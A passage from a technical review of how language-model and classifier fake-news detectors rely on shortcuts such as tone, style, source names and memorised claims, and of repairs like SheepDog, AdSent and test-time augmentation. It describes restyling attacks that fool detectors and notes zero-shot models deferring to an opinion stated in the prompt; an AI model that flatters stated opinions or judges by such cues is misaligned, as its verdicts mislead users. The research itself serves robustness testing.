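A judge that checks claims against stored facts should lose accuracy when real names are replaced with invented ones, because no one can know whether an invented company suppressed reports of side effects. If its accuracy hardly changes, it probably made little use of facts about the real company and relied on how plausible that kind of claim sounds. It may also have recognised a well-known claim despite the new names. One renamed item, for instance, is about three healers who "die suddenly" after their medical center required a fourth "Zeta-19" vaccine.

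Llama 3 70B's results are consistent with memorisation. It had the highest accuracy of all 17 models on the original LIAR2 claims, lost almost ten points when the names changed, and did poorly on the new items. However, changing the names would also lower its score if it had been using real knowledge about the people named.

#### Training a model on the answers

Xu and Yan also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on contaminated data. In the most extreme case, the data included the test items with their labels. The model was 3 points more accurate on renamed claims than on the originals before this training, and 18 points less accurate afterwards. The renaming test can therefore detect heavy memorisation, and none of the 17 models had a gap that large. With a tenth as much contamination, the gap was only 5 points, so the test could miss milder cases.

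The paper's headline figure, that contamination inflates performance by up to 23%, comes from this experiment, in which the model's score on recent claims rose from 62% to 85% after it was trained on the answers. The result shows how much deliberate contamination can raise a score, but it doesn't estimate how much memorisation inflates the scores of existing judges.

The combined TripleFact score is designed to resist such inflation:

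score = (1 + change after renaming) × (score on new items + score on recent claims) / 2

The combined score was 0.53 before contamination and stayed between 0.49 and 0.57 in all the contaminated versions, because a larger penalty from the third test largely offset higher scores on the first two. The third test gives the same penalty to a model that loses accuracy because it had real knowledge of the people named.

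The results for o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, give more support to the idea that judges use content. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 on the new items by 8 points. More reasoning can't add facts the model never learned, so it must have helped the model use what it already knew or assess how likely each story was. The test doesn't show which, and with 200 items the size of the gain is uncertain.

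### Judging by language alone

In *Too Good to Be True?* (2025), Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo told four models to disregard any prior knowledge and judge news articles by their coherence, arguments, use of sources, style and sensational language. They used 92 true articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC and 92 fake ones collected through fact-checking sites.

All four models caught between 94.6% and 100% of the fakes. They differed much more on true articles. Llama 3.1 70B accepted over 90% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 57.6%, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 each accepted fewer than 40%. Overall accuracy was 92.9% for Llama and 77.2% for Claude. Three of the four models therefore combined a high detection rate with a strong tendency to call articles fake.

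Llama 3.1 8B did the opposite with neutral articles in the sentiment tests, where it missed most of the fakes. One likely reason for the difference is the prompt, in which Gambarra and colleagues told the models that they were fake news detectors and listed signs of deception to look for. When a second prompt added definitions and examples of four kinds of falsehood, Llama's overall accuracy fell by 13.9 points, mainly because it rejected more true articles. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly.

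Llama's 92.9% score is weak evidence that language alone reveals a false story. The true articles came from professional newsrooms and the fakes from other outlets, so a model could separate many of them by house style, as the word-count classifiers did in the ISOT corpus. The fakes had also circulated widely enough to attract fact-checkers, and the models may have recognised some of them despite being told to ignore prior knowledge.

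The researchers also asked the models to mark the false passages. They scored each answer by its Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of words that both the model and the annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. They counted an answer as correct if its coefficient was above 0.8. This threshold is strict. If the false passage has 20 different words and the model marks those and ten others, the coefficient is 20/30, or 0.67, and the answer counts as wrong.

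For articles that were only partly false, the two best models, Llama and Claude, marked the right passages in 38% of cases. Claude reached 87% on entirely false articles, where marking the whole text is enough. The models could reject an article without finding the false part, which suggests they were responding to its general character. But they had been told not to use their knowledge, and without it they could not have found a false sentence that reads like the sentences around it.

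### Ratings of news outlets and the effect of a named author

A judge rating a whole publisher can use the publisher's reputation and political vocabulary as cues. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the largest Llama 3.1 text from the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. It compared their answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against fixed criteria.

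The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed with it less often on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini called a third of these unreliable. All three models rejected reliable right-leaning sites substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The models could be using political vocabulary as a cue, although the comparison depends on NewsGuard having applied its criteria equally across the political spectrum.

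Each model also listed keywords to explain its rating. For reliable sites, the keywords included "neutral tone", "factual reporting" and "local news". For unreliable sites, they included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy", along with words from the homepages such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The word "politics" appeared often for both groups, so the subject alone did not determine the rating.

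The team's later version of the work, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), warns of a shift from reasoning by norms towards "pattern-based approximation". Sapienza University of Rome's summary of the research, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, reports that people used rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural features and on words associated with reputation or ideology.

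A model may also have learned an outlet's reputation. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that eight language models could rate most of the outlets they were asked about, though larger models more often declined to give a rating for lack of information.

A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only the author named in the prompt. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used this test on four models (OpenAI's o3-mini and versions of Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek). The models evaluated 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, producing 192,000 evaluations, or 40 per statement.

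The University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice reports that the models largely agreed with one another when the prompt named no author, but that naming a source systematically biased their evaluations. The statements were identical in both cases, so their content can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence of reliance on a cue than the homepage study, because the researchers controlled the cue. However, the models were evaluating statements, many of them on contested topics, rather than classifying them as true or fake. A text-only judge would have the same problem only when an article names its author or quotes someone.

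### Whether a judge's stated reasons are reliable

A language model judge can explain its verdict, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. So the explanation can be plausible without describing what led to the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the verdict.

Researchers can test whether a judge's explanation is faithful by changing the feature it mentions. If a judge rejects the Eastmere item because of its "emotional language", they can show it the same claim in calm language. If the judge still rejects the claim, the emotional language was not decisive. They can also change a feature that the explanation leaves out, such as the author's name. If the verdict changes, the explanation was incomplete.

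Two of the studies above rely on models' explanations without testing them in this way. Gambarra and colleagues chose their prompt by checking whether the models' explanations for six articles mentioned known facts. A model could have recognised a famous hoax and still written about its sensational tone. The keywords collected by Loru and colleagues have the same weakness. To find out whether "deep state" affected a rating, the researchers would have to delete the phrase from the homepage and have the model rate it again.

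The explanations were often wrong even about the articles themselves. When Gambarra and colleagues asked for the type of each falsehood, Claude marked and classified the plainly false passages correctly in 27 of 78 articles, and no other model did so in more than 8, although the models had rejected nearly all of these articles. In Scientific American, researchers who asked leading models to state their criteria for judging headlines argue that the models often match human answers without reasoning the way humans do.

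Instead of asking a model for reasons, researchers could also train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. A frozen-encoder detector has the same design, so the probe may also learn a cue instead of truth. Even if the probe passed tests with reversed cues, this would show only that the vectors contain the information, not that the model uses it.

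Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models store more knowledge, which should raise their fact sensitivity on claims like those in NQ-Misinfo. But the large losses of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, in *MANTIS* suggest that more knowledge doesn't necessarily reduce wording sensitivity. None of these studies measured both kinds of sensitivity on the same claims, for either the older judges or the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

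## Repairs as tests of the explanations

A method for making detectors more robust can also test why they fail. If removing a cue restores a detector's accuracy and nothing else changes, then reliance on that cue caused the failure. Researchers mostly develop these methods to improve detectors, so they tend to change several things at once, and only some of their comparisons isolate a cause.

### Rewriting every text before training and testing

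Wan and colleagues followed their planted-cue tests with a repair called SMF (shortcut mitigation framework). After the cue is planted, a language model rewrites every training and test text again. It paraphrases the text, summarises its facts without sentiment or intonation, or makes it emotionally neutral. The detector is trained and tested only on these new versions. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy on the 16 datasets when the cue is reversed in the test data. Its accuracy on the original texts was 80.2%.

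| Planted cue | No repair | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 11.2% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Age | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's vocabulary but usually not its sentiment, and a check with a sentiment classifier showed that these paraphrases kept the sentiment planted in them. Paraphrasing raised accuracy by 50 points when the cue was word choice and by 3.5 points when it was sentiment. This difference is good evidence that the cue itself caused the failure, because a general benefit of paraphrasing, such as cleaner text, should have raised accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

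Wan and colleagues report the improvements as percentages of the starting score, which makes them look enormous. DeBERTa's rise from 6.4% to 56.9% is a gain of 783%. But replacing DeBERTa with a coin flip would raise the score from 6.4% to 50%, a gain of 681%. Under general rewriting, the best repair gained 223%, and a coin flip would have gained 346%. A more useful figure is the share of the lost accuracy that the repair recovers:

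recovery = (repaired score − unrepaired score) / (original score − unrepaired score)

This comes to 68% for word choice and 36% for general rewriting. Even the 68% overstates the recovery, because a detector can go from 6.4% to 50% just by ignoring the cue. It has to tell real from fake only to score above 50%, and DeBERTa regained about 7 of the 30 points it originally had above that level.

With an accuracy of 36.2%, DeBERTa still followed the planted cue on nearly two thirds of the items. One likely reason is that general rewriting sometimes adds invented details, which a summary can keep as if they were facts. The planted cue also matches every training label, so any trace that survives the repair still predicts those labels perfectly. Applying two repairs in a row helped with some cues. On the AntiVax tweets, neutralising the text and then summarising it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under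 planted sentiment from 44.8% with neutralising alone to 69.2%. Under general rewriting, the same combination reached only 34.2%.

The age row shows roughly how much harm the repair itself does, because the rewriting had added almost no cue there. DeBERTa lost between 2 and 5 points in that row. This loss is too small to explain why DeBERTa stayed so far below 80.2% in the other rows, so remaining traces of the cue probably account for most of the shortfall.

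### Restyled copies of the training articles

SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues built to withstand their publisher-style attack, leaves the test articles alone and changes the training. It has three parts:

1. **Restyled copies.** GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a sober tone ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and once in a lurid one ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). Real and fake articles both get both versions, so the tone of a copy says nothing about its label.
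2. **Agreement between copies.** A fine-tuned RoBERTa gives a verdict on the original and on each copy, and training penalises any difference.
3. **Reasons.** GPT-3.5 chooses which of four problems each fake article has: no credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, or conflict with reputable sources. A second classifier on top of RoBERTa learns to predict these choices. For real articles, the correct answer is always "none".

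The training loss adds up three terms:

loss = loss on the original article's label + agreement loss + loss on the reasons

agreement loss = ½ × [D(p_sober, p) + D(p_lurid, p)]

Here p is the pair of probabilities for the original article, and p_sober and p_lurid are the pairs for its copies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the detector gives the angry Eastmere item a 90% probability of being fake and its sober copy 30%, the agreement loss pushes the two probabilities together. A detector could satisfy the agreement loss by giving every article the same verdict, but the first term prevents that.

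Wu and colleagues removed the parts in turn. The table shows macro-F1 on articles restyled after CNN and the National Enquirer.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2% | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| SheepDog without restyled copies | 76.7% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| SheepDog without reasons | 80.7% | 73.7% | 84.8% |
| SheepDog, complete | 81.0% | 74.5% | 85.6% |

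Nearly all of the benefit comes from the copies. Without them, SheepDog drops to the level of ordinary RoBERTa, while removing the reasons lowers its score by less than a point. Removing the copies also removes the agreement loss, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Another detector in the study trains BERT to agree across copies that were translated into another language and back, which changes the wording but not much of the style. It scored 62.2% on restyled LUN articles, compared with 56.4% for ordinary BERT and 80.4% for a BERT version of SheepDog. Agreement training therefore seems to need copies that differ in the cue the detector should stop relying on.

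SheepDog's results also depended on the kind of copy. On LUN, it reached about 86% with "sensational" lurid copies and about 77% with "emotionally triggering" ones. The test articles imitate a tabloid, so the sensational copies probably matched them more closely.

SheepDog also improved on LUN articles in their original style, scoring 93.0% against RoBERTa's 82.1%. The publishers in LUN's test set don't appear in its training set, so a house style learned in training is of little use there. This is stronger evidence than the result on restyled articles, because it shows that reliance on style was already lowering RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary articles. It doesn't show that SheepDog judges whether the articles are true, since SheepDog may use topic or some other feature that survives restyling.

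### Training on neutral articles

AdSent, by Tahmasebi and colleagues, combines the two approaches. A language model rewrites every training article in a neutral tone, and Llama 3.1 learns from the neutral versions to answer "real" or "fake". Each new article goes through the same neutralising step before the detector classifies it. The table gives results for neutralised test articles.

| Model | PolitiFact: real accepted | Fakes caught | Macro-F1 | GossipCop: real accepted | Fakes caught | Macro-F1 |
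|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 88.9% | 35.6% | 59.3% | 79.5% | 25.4% | 48.7% |
| SheepDog | 68.9% | 97.8% | 83.0% | 7.3% | 96.5% | 39.6% |
| AdSent | 91.1% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 88.6% | 72.3% | 78.3% |

On GossipCop, SheepDog labelled almost every real article as fake, although an ordinary DeBERTa scored 70.4% on the same texts. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that robustness to style doesn't fully carry over to sentiment. That is hard to reconcile with SheepDog's training data, which included neutral copies of both real and fake articles. SheepDog may instead have reacted to some other trace that the neutralising model left in the texts, but the study didn't test for one.

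For the zero-shot judge, neutralising was no repair at all, since it cost Llama 3.1 13 points on PolitiFact.

Fine-tuning on neutral articles then raised the same model's score by 28 points on PolitiFact and 30 on GossipCop. AdSent accepted more real articles and caught more fakes, so a shift towards answering "fake" can't explain the gain. The gain also suggests that training on labels doesn't always make a model rely on tone instead of judging content, because that reliance would have helped little on articles with hardly any tone left.

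The experiment did not include Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the original articles, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from neutral training texts and how much from training on labels of any kind. The closest substitute is the LLaMA2-13B experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which adding restyled copies to the fine-tuning data raised scores under attack by 7 to 8 points.

The SheepDog experiments are clearer evidence against blaming fine-tuning itself. They compare two detectors that start from the same RoBERTa model and have all their weights adjusted in training, but only one is also trained on restyled copies of the articles. That detector scores 85.6% on restyled LUN articles, while the other scores 53.3%. If adjusting the weights were enough to destroy the ability to judge content, both should have failed. Changing the pretrained weights may still do some harm, since penalizing those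 changes recovered part of the lost performance on HANS without any change to the data. In these news experiments, though, the choice of training texts made the larger difference.

It is less clear what AdSent learned. On PolitiFact articles restyled after various publishers, it scored 84% to 88%, against 80% to 82% for SheepDog, which was designed for that attack. Neutralising an article presumably removes much of its tabloid style along with its emotion, but the training and test articles came from the same collection, so topics and names could also have helped. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested transfer by training both detectors on PolitiFact and running them on LUN. AdSent did better than SheepDog, whose macro-F1 was only 66.3% on the original LUN articles and 59.7% on neutral versions.

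### Changing the cue without retraining

A repair applied only at test time is a more direct check on whether fine-tuning has erased an ability, because it leaves the model unchanged. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) give a model several versions of each text that differ only in the cue, then average its answers.

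The earlier example of a cue at 95% and a content signal at 70% shows why this can work. The cue moves the detector's score by 2.94 and the content by 0.85. If an item's content suggests that it is fake, the angry version scores 2.94 + 0.85 = 3.79, a 98% probability of fake, and the calm version scores −2.94 + 0.85 = −2.09, or 11%. The two probabilities average 54%, so the verdict is "fake". If the content suggests that the item is real, the average is 46%. The averaged verdict always follows the content, although the detector itself has not changed. Matton and colleagues prove more generally that when the cue and the content are independent within each class, the average with fixed weights ranks texts in the same order as the best possible predictor that ignores the cue.

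The experiments covered six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and two tasks. In one, the model grades a maths solution, and the cue is a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is gender. The cue had a 95% link with the label in the fine-tuning data, and the test data reversed that link. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other, so guessing would score about 0.5.

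| Model | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the misleading cue | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| The same, averaged over versions | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |
| Zero-shot | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| The same, averaged over versions | 0.609 | 0.792 |

On occupations, averaging made the models trained on the misleading link perform as well as models never trained on it. Fine-tuning had added a response to gender without damaging the models' existing information about lawyers' work. On maths, averaging only partly restored performance.

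In the zero-shot maths test, models with no training on the task did almost as badly as those that had learned the misleading link, because they tended to agree with whatever opinion the prompt contained. A built-in preference can therefore harm performance almost as much as a learned shortcut, which matters when comparing zero-shot judges with trained detectors. Neither task involves news, and a user's opinion is a much more obvious cue than the tone of an article, so the size of the effect may be different in misinformation detection.

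### Cues that nobody has named

All of these repairs start from a cue someone has already identified. *MANTIS* suggests how much a repair for one cue can miss. Of the GossipCop articles that zero-shot Llama 3.1 first judged correctly, it misjudged 41 only after a change of writing style, 42 only after a change of emotion and 82 only after a change of framing.

Its own training method therefore covers all three. GPT-5-mini prepares six rewrites of each training article, two for each kind of change. At every training step, the method finds the rewrite with the highest loss and trains Llama 3.1 on that one together with the original:

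loss = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the hardest rewrite

with λ at about 0.7. In tests, at least one of the three changes overturned 7.5% of the model's correct verdicts on PolitiFact and 5.1% on GossipCop. The best rival figures were 8.6% on both. On PolitiFact, where the test set has 90 articles, that lead amounts to about one article. The gap to the zero-shot judges is much larger, since they lost at least 21% of their correct verdicts there. A fine-tuned Llama can thus be steadier than a prompted one.

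SheepDog did well in this comparison, even though its performance collapsed on neutralised GossipCop articles. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests in *MANTIS* neutralise only the fake articles, so a detector that mistakes neutral real articles for fakes would not score any lower.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, try to find the cues automatically. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. Statistical tests select the patterns that correlate with a label. A language model then edits each selected pattern out of some texts, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's confidence in that label falls.

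The last step matters because a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. In the inference dataset MNLI, the word "never" is correlated with the contradiction label. After training on the same data, BERT relied on several patterns linked to that label that RoBERTa ignored. Retraining the last layer on groups balanced for the confirmed patterns raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. On sentiment tasks, where the method found no pattern that the model used, balancing the data for the merely correlated ones didn't help, which makes these tasks a useful negative control. Ravuru and Srivastava did not apply the method to news, where removing a publisher's style would take far more than a small edit.

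### What the rewriting model adds or changes

A repair that relies on rewriting inherits the errors of the rewriting model. SheepDog trains on objective-sounding copies like those Wu and colleagues checked, so up to about one in seven of its copies may have a label that no longer quite fits. AdSent's neutral versions passed a much smaller check.

The rewriting model can also leave its own traces in the articles. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, including the 2023 paper *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. A trace does little harm if it appears equally in real and fake articles, but it becomes a new shortcut if the model rewrites the two differently, for instance by adding "reportedly" to claims that seem doubtful. AdSent could learn this shortcut because a language model neutralises both its training and its test articles.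 The zero-shot judge would receive the same words but would not have been trained to associate them with either label.

SheepDog had a similar advantage, since GPT-3.5 produced both its training copies and the attacks. Wu and colleagues checked this by generating the training copies with LLaMA2-13B instead. SheepDog's score fell from 85.6% to 81.9% on restyled LUN articles and barely changed on the other two datasets, so training on GPT-3.5's style can explain only a small part of the improvement.

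### Hybrid detectors

Giving the detector better information about the content can also weaken a shortcut. In the worked example, if retrieved evidence raised the accuracy of the content signal from 70% to 97%, the signal's weight would rise to 3.48, and the detector would follow it whenever it disagreed with the cue. Several recent systems combine a trained detector with a language model's judgement or with search results, though their designers were mostly trying to improve accuracy.

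In *FactGuard*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to extract the topic and main events from each article and comment on anything that conflicts with common sense. A trained encoder reads the extract, the comments and the original article, and a learned weight controls how much the comments count. They report better accuracy and robustness than earlier methods on GossipCop and a Chinese dataset. The extract should contain less of the article's style, but the classifier still receives the original text, so it can still use the shortcut. A smaller version, designed to run with less compute, is trained to imitate the full system and receives only the original text.

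The survey *The Paradigm Shift* (2026) describes MRCD, in which a small and a large language model work together over several rounds while retrieving relevant knowledge. The survey reports that MRCD improved measures such as precision and recall by over 20% in tests on Pheme and Twitter16. The Twitter16 result is weak evidence that MRCD assesses content better, because posting time alone predicts that dataset's labels well.

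*Verify as You Go* (2026) replaces the trained detector with FakeCheckRAG, a system that gives a language model retrieved evidence. It uses no training data, so it can't learn a dataset's shortcuts. On PolitiFact and LIAR, it beat eleven other methods, seven of which also used evidence. A built-in preference could still affect how the model reads an article or chooses between sources, and scores on existing datasets can't rule that out.

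Retrieval helps least with breaking news, because there may be nothing reliable to find. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) presents EASE, a system that uses external evidence if there is enough of it and otherwise relies on a language model's reasoning. If that reasoning looks unreliable, EASE uses a component trained on sentiment to help classify the story, although sentiment is one of the cues that the other repairs are meant to remove.
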